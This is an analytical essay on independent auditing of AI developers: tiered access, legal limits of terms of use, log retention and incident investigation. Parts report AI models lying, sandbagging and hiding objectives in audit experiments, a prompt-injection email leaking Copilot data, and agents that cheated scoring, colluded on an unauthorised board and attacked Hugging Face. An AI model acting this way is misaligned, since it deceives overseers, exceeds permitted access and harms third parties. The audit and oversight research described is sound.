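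Remote access can achieve some of the same things. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces through which auditors run white-box tests without downloading the weights. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer chip, could also hide the auditor's test questions so the developer cannot train its model to pass them. The software organisation OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems outside commercial use.

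Under tiered access, the depth of access depends on what the auditor needs to find out and how serious the risk is. An auditor testing a filter may need only an API that lets them switch it off. To find out whether executives followed the company's release policy, the auditor needs decision records and interviews. The developer can keep unrelated secrets confidential while giving the auditor closer access to the relevant evidence.

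Brundage and colleagues propose that the full audit report go to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The company could publish a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. This would keep the company's sensitive details out of public view and let the auditor use evidence in the full report that it could not publish. Everyone else would learn the audit's scope and conclusions but would have to trust the auditor about the evidence.

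Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much trust an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration and estimated cost | What the auditor gains | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to several model versions, reasoning traces, tests with filters on and off, some internal documents | The weights and most internal records |
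| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | A partial view of model internals, samples of training and testing logs, information on past incidents, staff interviews | Records outside the samples and the agreed scope |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, safety-related internal messages, authority to examine any area | Protection against disclosure, but no area closed to the auditor |
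| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, inspections at short notice by separate teams | Protection against disclosure, but little room to hide anything from the auditors |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but the auditor mostly takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat some internal tests and detect cherry-picked results. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one in use, which Abraham and Bucknall found no outsider could do from public information. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment, and an AAL-4 audit is meant to detect deliberate deception by a company with ample resources.

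Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. An incident investigator might need more than AAL-2 offers, because samples of training and testing logs may not include the customer request that led to the harm.

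### Would companies share if they had protection?

Fear of leaks does not seem to be the main obstacle to deep access, because AI companies have always been able to use nondisclosure agreements and such access is still rare. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only black-box access and very few had anything deeper. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) observes that companies remain reluctant to grant model access even as policymakers discuss tiered schemes. A company may also worry that an audit will delay a launch or reveal a failure that leads to a lawsuit, and confidentiality removes only part of that worry.

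Defenders can reply that a signed confidentiality agreement alone never gave enough protection, and that the technical methods are not yet ready for the largest models. That could explain why companies still withhold weights, but it doesn't explain well why they withhold meeting notes or incident reports, which a lawyer could read in a locked room today. Brundage and colleagues would use confidentiality to remove an objection to audits, and outside pressure to give companies a reason to accept them. They want insurers, investors and customers to favour audited companies, and governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses.

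*Outsider Oversight* (2022) also warns that even hired auditors get access only on the audited company's terms, and cites research in which managers' screening of information and interviews contributed to poor audits. The excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get written approval before they publish. OpenAI's confidential information includes the assessor's own work and the outputs of any model version not yet public. If an assessor finds a serious fault in an early version that OpenAI never releases, the findings could remain confidential even after a later version goes on sale.

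OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Trade secret law gives it a reason to check for confidential information, but not to hold approval power over the auditor's conclusions. OpenAI also offers to pay its assessors and says payment never depends on the results. An assessor who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to criticise the company. Brundage and colleagues recognise this risk in any system where companies choose their own auditors.

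In reply, they would keep the secrecy but take away much of the company's control. Auditors would choose their own methods, the main terms of engagement would be standard and public, and an oversight body would inspect the auditors' work. Financial auditing provides some support for this. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study that found higher-quality audits among firms subject to inspection by the US audit regulator. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) would combine nondisclosure clauses with safe harbors for auditors, and Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbors, so confidentiality does not have to limit independent testing.

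If a company refuses access without good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors already can. But this penalty works only once an audit has begun. If a company never agrees to an audit, there is no report in which its refusal would count against it, unless a customer, insurer or government demands an audit.

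## The case that possession matters more than legal title

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that US courts may well refuse to enforce many of the conditions that AI companies attach to their models and outputs. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley is a law professor at Stanford. When they wrote, they knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order against someone who broke these conditions. Their argument casts doubt on an assumption shared by critics who want companies to waive the terms and defenders of confidentiality who want courts to enforce them, namely that the terms have legal force.

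Henderson and Lemley write mainly about competition and misuse, but their argument also matters for audits. If a developer has little legal control over outputs that have left its servers, its main power is over the service and the records it still holds. It stores the logs, decides when to delete them and can close accounts.

### Copyright in outputs

A software company can usually enforce a licence through copyright, because a customer who copies the software without meeting the licence's conditions infringes. This requires a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think AI developers have none in their models' outputs.

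US copyright requires a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks a system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system, not the user, determines the rhymes, the words in each line and the structure. The Office compared such prompts to instructions given to a commissioned artist and concluded that the poem has no human author.

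The Office kept to this view in its January 2025 report, which found that with current technology "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make users the authors (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025). A tool that gave users finer control could change that finding. People can already own part of a work. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), copyright can cover an output if a human author determined enough of its expressive elements, for instance because the author's own work is still perceptible in it.

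The courts have ruled on a simpler case, in which the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture that his system, the Creativity Machine, had made on its own. The Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The appeals court held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being".

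The Supreme Court gave no reasons for declining to hear Thaler's case, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in a later case. Thaler's claim was also extreme because it involved no traditional human contribution. Someone who heavily rewrites an output has a better claim, but the developer has hardly any claim in either situation. Henderson and Lemley conclude that if anybody owns an output, it is probably the user.

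Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights probably lack copyright too, because weights are functional and an automated process sets them. This argument is less secure, because courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't readily read it. They reply that software produces object code from source code that programmers write, whereas nobody writes the weights.

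The copyright analysis of outputs should apply equally to a reasoning trace, which is also machine-written text. But even without copyright, a developer can keep a trace private as a trade secret.

### Contracts that imitate copyright

Without a copyright, a developer can still sue for breach of contract. The main obstacle is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides state law in areas Congress has reserved or where the two conflict. Contract law is state law, and section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether a claim has an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) describes a split among federal appeals courts over whether the mere existence of a contract term is enough to supply that element.

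In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that came inside a product's packaging and forbade commercial use of a database. The court reasoned that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright. Since every contract involves an agreement, courts that follow this approach almost never let section 301 of the Copyright Act override one.

The Second Circuit took a stricter view in 2022, in a case Genius had brought against Google. Genius runs a website where music fans transcribe lyrics, and it accused Google of copying the transcriptions. It didn't own the lyrics, so it relied on its terms of service. The court rejected the claim because Genius was using the terms to control reproduction, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley see distillation as almost the same situation, because a developer would be suing over the reuse of outputs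 it doesn't own.

Judge William Alsup, of a federal district court in California, reasoned differently in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data collected and sold public posts from the social network X. X doesn't own its users' posts and has only a non-exclusive licence to display them. Alsup considered whether enforcing X's claims would obstruct the purposes of copyright law, a test called conflict preemption. He found that enforcement would give X a power to exclude others that its licence did not include, and would deny Bright Data the chance to argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. It would also let X control material that Congress meant to leave free, such as user names and likes.

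The contract claim was also weak because, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*, X had not alleged any damage from the unauthorised access, and California law gives no remedy for a breach that causes no damage. An AI company that disclaims ownership of its outputs could have similar trouble showing that a tester's breach had harmed it.

How far other courts will follow Alsup is uncertain. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the legal scholar Guy Rub welcomed the ruling but called it one of very few to use conflict preemption in this context. A commentary on JD Supra questioned how user names and likes could support preemption if they fall outside copyright's scope. Henderson and Lemley answer a similar objection about AI outputs by citing the history of the Copyright Act, which shows that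 Congress meant to stop states from protecting works too unoriginal for copyright. They acknowledge that no court had directly decided whether that rule covers machine-written text.

In November 2024 the court let X pursue part of its case, an amended claim for trespass, after X alleged that scraping had caused server failures and slowed the site for users. A tester whose automated requests slowed an AI service might face a similar claim.

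Of a developer's terms, Henderson and Lemley think competing-product clauses are the most likely to be preempted, because they come closest to private copyright and restrict competition. Terms against misuse, such as impersonating a real person, are more likely to survive because they protect something other than control over copying. By the same reasoning, a ban on bypassing safeguards may be easier to enforce than a ban on training a rival model, and safety testers are more likely to break the ban on bypassing safeguards.

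The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act poses a limited threat to outside researchers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer do not exceed that access merely by breaking the rules on how to use it. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaching a public AI service's terms does not by itself violate the Act. They think a company would have a stronger case against someone who got around its login system, which is a risk for researchers who try to return after a suspension.

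### People who never agreed

Unlike copyright, a contract binds only the people who accept it. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, distinguished three ways of presenting terms online. Terms that a user must click to accept are enforceable, terms that are only posted somewhere on a website are not, and a sign-in page with a notice near the button falls in between. Henderson and Lemley found that many AI companies now present their terms well enough to form a contract, so most testers who register are probably bound by one.

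Whoever receives the outputs next has no such contract. Suppose shoppers who dealt with the refund agent described earlier send their chat transcripts to a consumer group. The group has accepted no terms from the laboratory and could analyse the transcripts or train a model on them. The laboratory might have a claim against people who shared outputs in breach of its terms, but Henderson and Lemley note that AI companies generally don't restrict such sharing. Researchers have already assembled large collections of chatbot records. WildChat, which Henderson and Lemley cite, contains a million logs of ChatGPT interactions.

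Privacy law would still limit what the consumer group could do with the shoppers' details. The transcripts would contain only what the shoppers saw, so the group would need help from the retailer or the host to get the agent's hidden reasoning, its refund commands or the model version behind each answer.

### Ending access without a court

On 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

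*Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's terms forbade customers "to build a competing product or service" with Claude, to train competing models on it without approval, or to reverse engineer it. Anthropic spokesperson Christopher Nulty said OpenAI's technical staff had directly violated the terms by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that companies routinely evaluate one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety. She called Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access disappointing, since OpenAI's API remained open to Anthropic.

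In a lawsuit, a judge would have had to decide whether comparing Claude with GPT-5 counted as building a competitor, whether federal law overrode the clause and what damage Anthropic had suffered. Anthropic could switch off the access without resolving any of these hard questions. A company also doesn't have to wait for a breach. In June 2025 Anthropic had withdrawn most of the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan cited limited computing capacity and said he thought it would be odd "to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

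Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI's access to Claude* quotes Anthropic's Nulty as saying that OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, although The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not clarified whether OpenAI would qualify for this exception. In practice, Anthropic would decide which tests counted. An independent auditor without a signed agreement would depend on the same discretion and have much less bargaining power than OpenAI.

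Developers have used this power to protect hidden reasoning too. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 report that OpenAI threatened to ban users who tried to trick a new model into revealing its thought process. But closing an account stops only new requests and does not erase answers that researchers have already saved, so they have good reason to keep copies as they go.

### Records that expire

OpenAI and Anthropic have similar default retention periods for business API customers. OpenAI's *Your data* says that abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, are normally kept for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company automatically deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions.

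Both companies also offer zero data retention to customers they approve. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines this as storing no customer data after the API returns its response, except to comply with law or combat misuse. According to ContentGrip's *Can zero-retention AI still catch harmful use?*, OpenAI made a similar promise in August 2026, with an exception for images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material. Consumer chats follow separate rules, which Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets out for Claude.

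| Service | Normal storage | What may last longer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Logs needed by law or to prevent harm; data that some API features store to complete a task |
| OpenAI API with zero retention | No prompts or responses after processing | Images flagged as apparent child sexual abuse material |
| Anthropic API | Inputs and outputs for up to 30 days | Files under the customer's control; data kept by agreement, to enforce the usage policy or to comply with law |
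| Anthropic API with zero retention | Nothing after the response | Data needed to comply with law or combat misuse; safety classifier results |
| Claude consumer chats (Anthropic) | Up to 30 days on Anthropic's systems after the user deletes a chat | Up to five years if the user allows training, under Anthropic's October 2025 terms |
| Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic) | Session transcripts until the customer deletes them | Transcripts that customers store themselves when they host the agents |
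| Business sessions on users' own machines, such as Claude Code (Anthropic) | Transcripts for six years, unless the organisation sets another period | None of these transcripts where zero retention applies |

One developer may therefore keep a record for six years, 30 days or not at all, depending on which product the customer chose and how they configured it, not on who owns the output.

In the refund example, the host had deleted the reasoning traces before the retailer noticed the problem, so no court order could have recovered them. If the retailer had noticed within a week of the last refund, the host would still have had the traces from all ten days. Under a zero-retention contract, the traces would have been gone by then too.

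Zero retention can also leave derived data without the text it came from. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with zero-retention contracts. An investigator might learn that a classifier had flagged a request but be unable to check whether the flag was right. Customers still have good reasons to choose zero retention. A hospital that leaves no copies with its AI supplier reduces the risk of a leak and can still keep its own logs. But the hospital then holds the only evidence, including any evidence of its own mistakes.

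Developers can also lengthen retention by changing their terms. In June 2026 Anthropic told customers who had no data retention that they would have to turn it on to use designated models. Where the records are kept depends on how a customer reaches those models. Anthropic handles the data from its own platform, including the version it offers through Amazon Web Services. Records from Amazon Bedrock, a separate Amazon service, stay with Amazon, and those from Google Cloud's agent platform stay with Google. An investigator has to find out which service the customer used before deciding whom to ask.

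Some researchers would give cloud companies formal duties as record-keepers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this idea and rates twenty methods of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems while they run. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already uses technology that the method could build on. A second rater scored seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five.

But Ansari finds that this readiness depends on a cooperative company running the model, and that no method is adequate against a highly capable state that runs a model itself. A dishonest operator could, for example, lie about which model it uses. The possession argument has the same weakness, because a rule that makes the operator keep records leaves the evidence with the party that may have the most to hide. If a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, there may be no outside host with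 a second copy of the records.

### Where legal rights still matter

Unenforceable terms can still discourage research. Henderson and Lemley cite work by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan showing that people feel obliged to keep contracts even when the law would not enforce them. They also report that AI companies have threatened researchers who published unwelcome results, claiming that they were distilling the companies' models.

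Meta's terms for Llama 3.2, a model that anyone can download, forbid users from circumventing its safety measures and make no exception for good-faith research. Meta cannot switch off a downloaded copy, so it can enforce this clause only through the threat of legal action. A safe harbor could still reassure researchers, even if a lawsuit against them would probably fail.

Negotiated contracts are also harder to challenge than mass terms of service. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, Alsup distinguished X's terms from "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties". A nondisclosure agreement between a developer and an auditing firm fits that description much better. Henderson and Lemley add that trade secret law has generally avoided preemption. A court could therefore refuse to enforce a competing-product clause against a distiller and still hold an auditor liable for leaking a reasoning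 trace. The case against developers' rights, though strong for outputs already in circulation, is much weaker for records that developers have kept secret.

Contractual rights can also determine who has to produce a record. In US federal lawsuits, a party must hand over relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and many courts count a legal right to obtain a document as control. If the retailer's contract entitles it to copies of the host's logs, a court can order the retailer to get them. Otherwise, the other side may need to subpoena the host separately, and the host may delete the logs while the parties are still arguing over access.

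OpenAI's and Anthropic's retention terms both make exceptions for legal duties. A statute can therefore require longer storage, and a court can order a company to stop deleting data, as one court did with ChatGPT logs. Such an order cannot restore deleted logs, so an investigator who suspects that a host holds evidence should ask it to preserve the logs before arguing about who owns them.

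## What auditors lose without internal records

The dispute over internal records matters only if auditors can learn things from them that they could not learn by testing the product. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argued that auditors need at least black-box access because it gives them concrete evidence about the system. The same year, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers have since begun to measure what deeper access adds. Their results vary widely with what the auditor wants to find out, and most concern a model's internals rather than its logs.

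### Trading access for queries

On 25 November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho published the most systematic of these experiments, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They varied an auditor's access to the model, number of queries, and computing power. They measured computing power by the size of the probe, a small neural network that carries out the audit. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's answer. Higher levels add a numerical score or word probabilities, then the hidden layers (the intermediate calculations between input and answer), starting with the layer nearest the output.

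For every combination, they trained probes and recorded how well the best one did. This result is P(ℓ, n, p), where ℓ is the level of access, n is the number of queries and p is the number of parameters in the probe. A level curve joins all the combinations with the same P, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. If a curve runs from high access with few queries to low access with many, an auditor with less access can get the same result by making more queries.

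Their lie-detection results for Mistral 24B, an open language model, are an example. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the reply's text and word probabilities but no hidden layers, probes trained on 3,000 transcripts averaged 0.883. With one hidden layer added, 180 transcripts were enough for 0.884. Adding the layer therefore helped about as much as training on seventeen times as many transcripts. For Qwen 72B, extra transcripts did not make up for the missing hidden layers. Probes scored 0.884 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.983 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer.

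For the fairness task, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers and used probes to estimate each one's fairness gap, |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other has a gap of 0.15. Access to the classifiers' internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Raising the number of queries, within a range of 4 to 100, reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from outputs alone. A company therefore hinders this kind of audit more by limiting queries or suspending accounts than by hiding its model's internals, which supports the critics of developers' terms.

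In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and chose substitute responses that reversed the real prediction but had about the same confidence. Probes that saw only yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries they had. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

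Auditors have to look deeper into a model to catch a developer who cheats more carefully. When the researchers chose substitute responses without matching their confidence to that of the originals, the numerical score alone allowed almost perfect detection. But every false response in the experiment was a genuine response to some other input, so a developer who forged the hidden layers themselves might be harder to catch.

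The lie detection tests used transcripts from four open models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In the transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and an instruction the user does not see tells the model to answer honestly or to deceive. On average, access to the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's score, and each layer further back added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The value of access also varied between models. Probes given only the reply text scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so full access could add much less on Gemma. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access for another.

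The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about weapons or cyberattacks, and the model lied by choosing a different answer than usual. On this test, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing, and using hidden layers gave slightly worse results than using word probabilities alone. The likely reason is overfitting, in which a probe given more detail learns features specific to its training examples.

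The original lie-detection task would have been much easier with the full log, because an investigator could have read the instruction to deceive. The researchers withheld that instruction from the probes, which had to detect the lie from the reply and the model's internals.

These exchange rates may not hold for commercial systems. The classifiers take only five inputs each, and the language models are far behind the current frontier. Goyal and colleagues also knew every correct answer in advance, which an auditor of a live system would not. They treat their scores as lower bounds because a better probe might score higher with the same resources.

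### Searching for hidden behaviour

An auditor often doesn't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem in a 2025 auditing game, in which teams with different access searched a model for a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, and a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that developers can withhold something useful, but it doesn't show how much the weights or the training data helped separately, because the successful team had both.

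Auditors with deep access also did poorly in another game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models and asked which ones were deliberately underperforming. The team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internals, but classified only one model correctly, missing a sandbagging model and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With permission to train the models and another 80 person-hours, it found the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. The result shows that auditors with white-box access can still be confidently wrong, though the opposing team had set out to fool them, and one contest over five models cannot give a reliable error rate.

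In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They built 56 versions of Llama 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret political loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

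With ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58% without using the model's internals. In each case, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, and the tool then did something a normal chat window does not allow, such as writing the first words of the model's reply or having it continue raw text. White-box tools, which use the model's internals, helped on some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. One white-box tool, which altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, cut the success rate to 22.3%.

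Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes ignored a useful tool, failed to separate evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. A stronger investigator might get more from white-box access. The investigator also lacked the training data, which the successful team had in the 2025 game. Still, a developer could give outsiders much of what helped most here without revealing any weights, by letting them control how the model receives its input and begins its answer.

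Letting the *AuditBench* investigator read records of 50 conversations from earlier automated tests lowered its overall success rate to 30.9%. It got better at detecting models that deferred too much to users, identifying them in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but worse at finding a hidden concern for animal welfare.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested such records more directly. They gave AI auditors transcripts of the target model's behaviour on related benchmarks, then measured how well the auditors could provoke three kinds of misconduct. The transcripts had no consistent effect on sycophancy or compliance with harmful requests, but they helped auditors get models to cheat on coding tasks. In one pairing, they raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Auditors who received only the abstract of the paper describing the benchmark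 did almost as well, so auditors seem to have gained more from knowing what to look for than from the records themselves.

### Reconstructing an event

These experiments test how well an auditor can discover a model's tendencies, but knowing those tendencies is not enough to explain a particular incident. Ezell and colleagues match the possible causes of an agent's failure with the records that would help confirm or rule out each one. Their scheme gives these matches for the invented refund agent.

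| Question | Records that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did a shopper's message contain a planted instruction? | The messages and any outside content the agent read |
| Did the agent act on it, or did it misread the refund policy? | Reasoning traces, responses and actions |
| Did a change to the system cause the refunds? | Model version, standing instructions, change logs |
| Did the software around the model mishandle its inputs or commands? | Separate logs for each component, such as filters |
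| Did the order-lookup tool fail or return the wrong records? | The tool's version, responses, error codes and state before and after |
| Can investigators re-run the event? | Complete inputs, exact model version, settings, and access to the same system |

Auditors may need records from several companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) observe in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the deployer's logs may better show how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's logs may reveal more about the tool's own effects. For example, a retailer could see why its agent ordered a refund but might need the payment company to confirm where the money went.

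The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows the limits of public information. Researchers found in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could work out from the public advisories that Copilot's filters had let through both the malicious email and the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for a genuine user request, or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway. Those faults might need different repairs. An investigator would need the activity logs, the reasoning traces and a record of changes to the defences to tell which fault occurred and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

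Sending the same email to Copilot again would not settle the matter, because the fix had changed the system. To re-run any incident, investigators need the model version from the time of the event, and outsiders usually cannot confirm which version they are using. Charnock and colleagues point out that independent replication requires continued access to the same model after newer ones replace it. Investigators also need everything the model received as input, which only a log preserves, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

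An investigator who tests the right model may still test it under different conditions from those of the original incident. Ezell and colleagues describe a support agent that normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice when a request limit blocks the lookup. An investigator who repeats the customer's question when traffic is low will get good advice and may conclude that nothing was wrong. The error code in the tool's log would show the cause.

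Re-running the agent is much more useful when investigators also have the records. With the original inputs, an investigator could remove the suspicious message and see whether the agent still sends the refund. Without them, a successful attack in the laboratory shows only that the system could have failed that way, which is weaker evidence about what happened to a particular customer.

Good records do not guarantee an explanation of why a model behaved as it did. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI had the training records and full access to the model, but could only hypothesize that several changes that each looked beneficial had combined badly. Logs can also omit earlier events. For instance, a browser agent's screenshots may not show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in a previous session.

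Ezell and colleagues argue for their framework but did not test whether investigators who follow it reach the right answer more often. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage. It also covers the use of language models to read incident reports and suggest possible causes. This can produce a useful list of possibilities, but someone would still need the logs to choose between them.

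### Measuring what logs add

Goyal and colleagues leave access to deployment logs and internal documentation for later work. The closest existing test appears to be *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which came two months before their paper. Dai, Yang and colleagues had five coding agents carry out fourteen tasks twice each, for 140 runs. They then asked three AI models from different companies to identify, from the record of each run, the software fault the agent had been trying to fix. The models named the fault in 91%, 81% and 74% of runs, but in 17% or less when they saw only the final code.

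The comparison somewhat overstates the value of the log, because the readers who had it also received a failed test's output and a list of code changes. Naming the bug that an agent was working on is also easier than explaining why an agent misbehaved. But the gap is large, and other evidence also suggests that logs help with diagnosis. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports that diagnosis of simulated failures succeeded in none of the cases without input and output logs, 37% of those with partial logs and 79% of those with complete logs.

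Dai and colleagues also found that readers could rarely tell whether a record was true. They altered one detail in each of 115 records, for instance by changing a failed test to a passed one. The most reliable AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Human readers caught 37% of the altered records.

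The underlying problem is that the software running the agent also writes the record. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks, and none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting that software. Some records were incomplete even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's replies from its records in 19 of 28 runs, with nothing to mark the gap. A digital seal does not solve this because it proves only that nobody changed the record after the software wrote it.

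An independent second record worked much better. From outside the agent's software, the researchers logged the agent's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, then compared this log with the agent's own record. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The tasks lasted seven minutes at most, and the method depends on an honest operator keeping the outside log.

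The company hosting the model can help check that operator's records. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in that test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. An investigator who doubted the retailer's account of the refunds could make the same comparison using the host's stored requests, if the host still had them.

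## Whether investigations by agreement can be independent

An investigator can check one company's log against another company's copy only if both companies cooperate. When OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI held the agents' reasoning, most of their messages and the models themselves. It let three outside researchers study part of this material. Their work is probably the best test so far of whether outsiders who need a company's permission can reach independent conclusions.

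### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for ways to cheat the scoring system. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were involved.

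OpenAI then brought in the nonprofit evaluator METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and set them out in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July. It began when a model first gained administrator access to an internal system and ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face.

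The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. METR had suggested versions of the first six in a blog post. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could help its case by shifting blame from its models to the test. The question was still fair, because ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and the investigators concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

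All other questions were off limits, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether the company's planned fixes would help. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. It did not pay the investigators, but it gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000.

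### What the investigators got

OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most entries were fragments of files. When reassembled, the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

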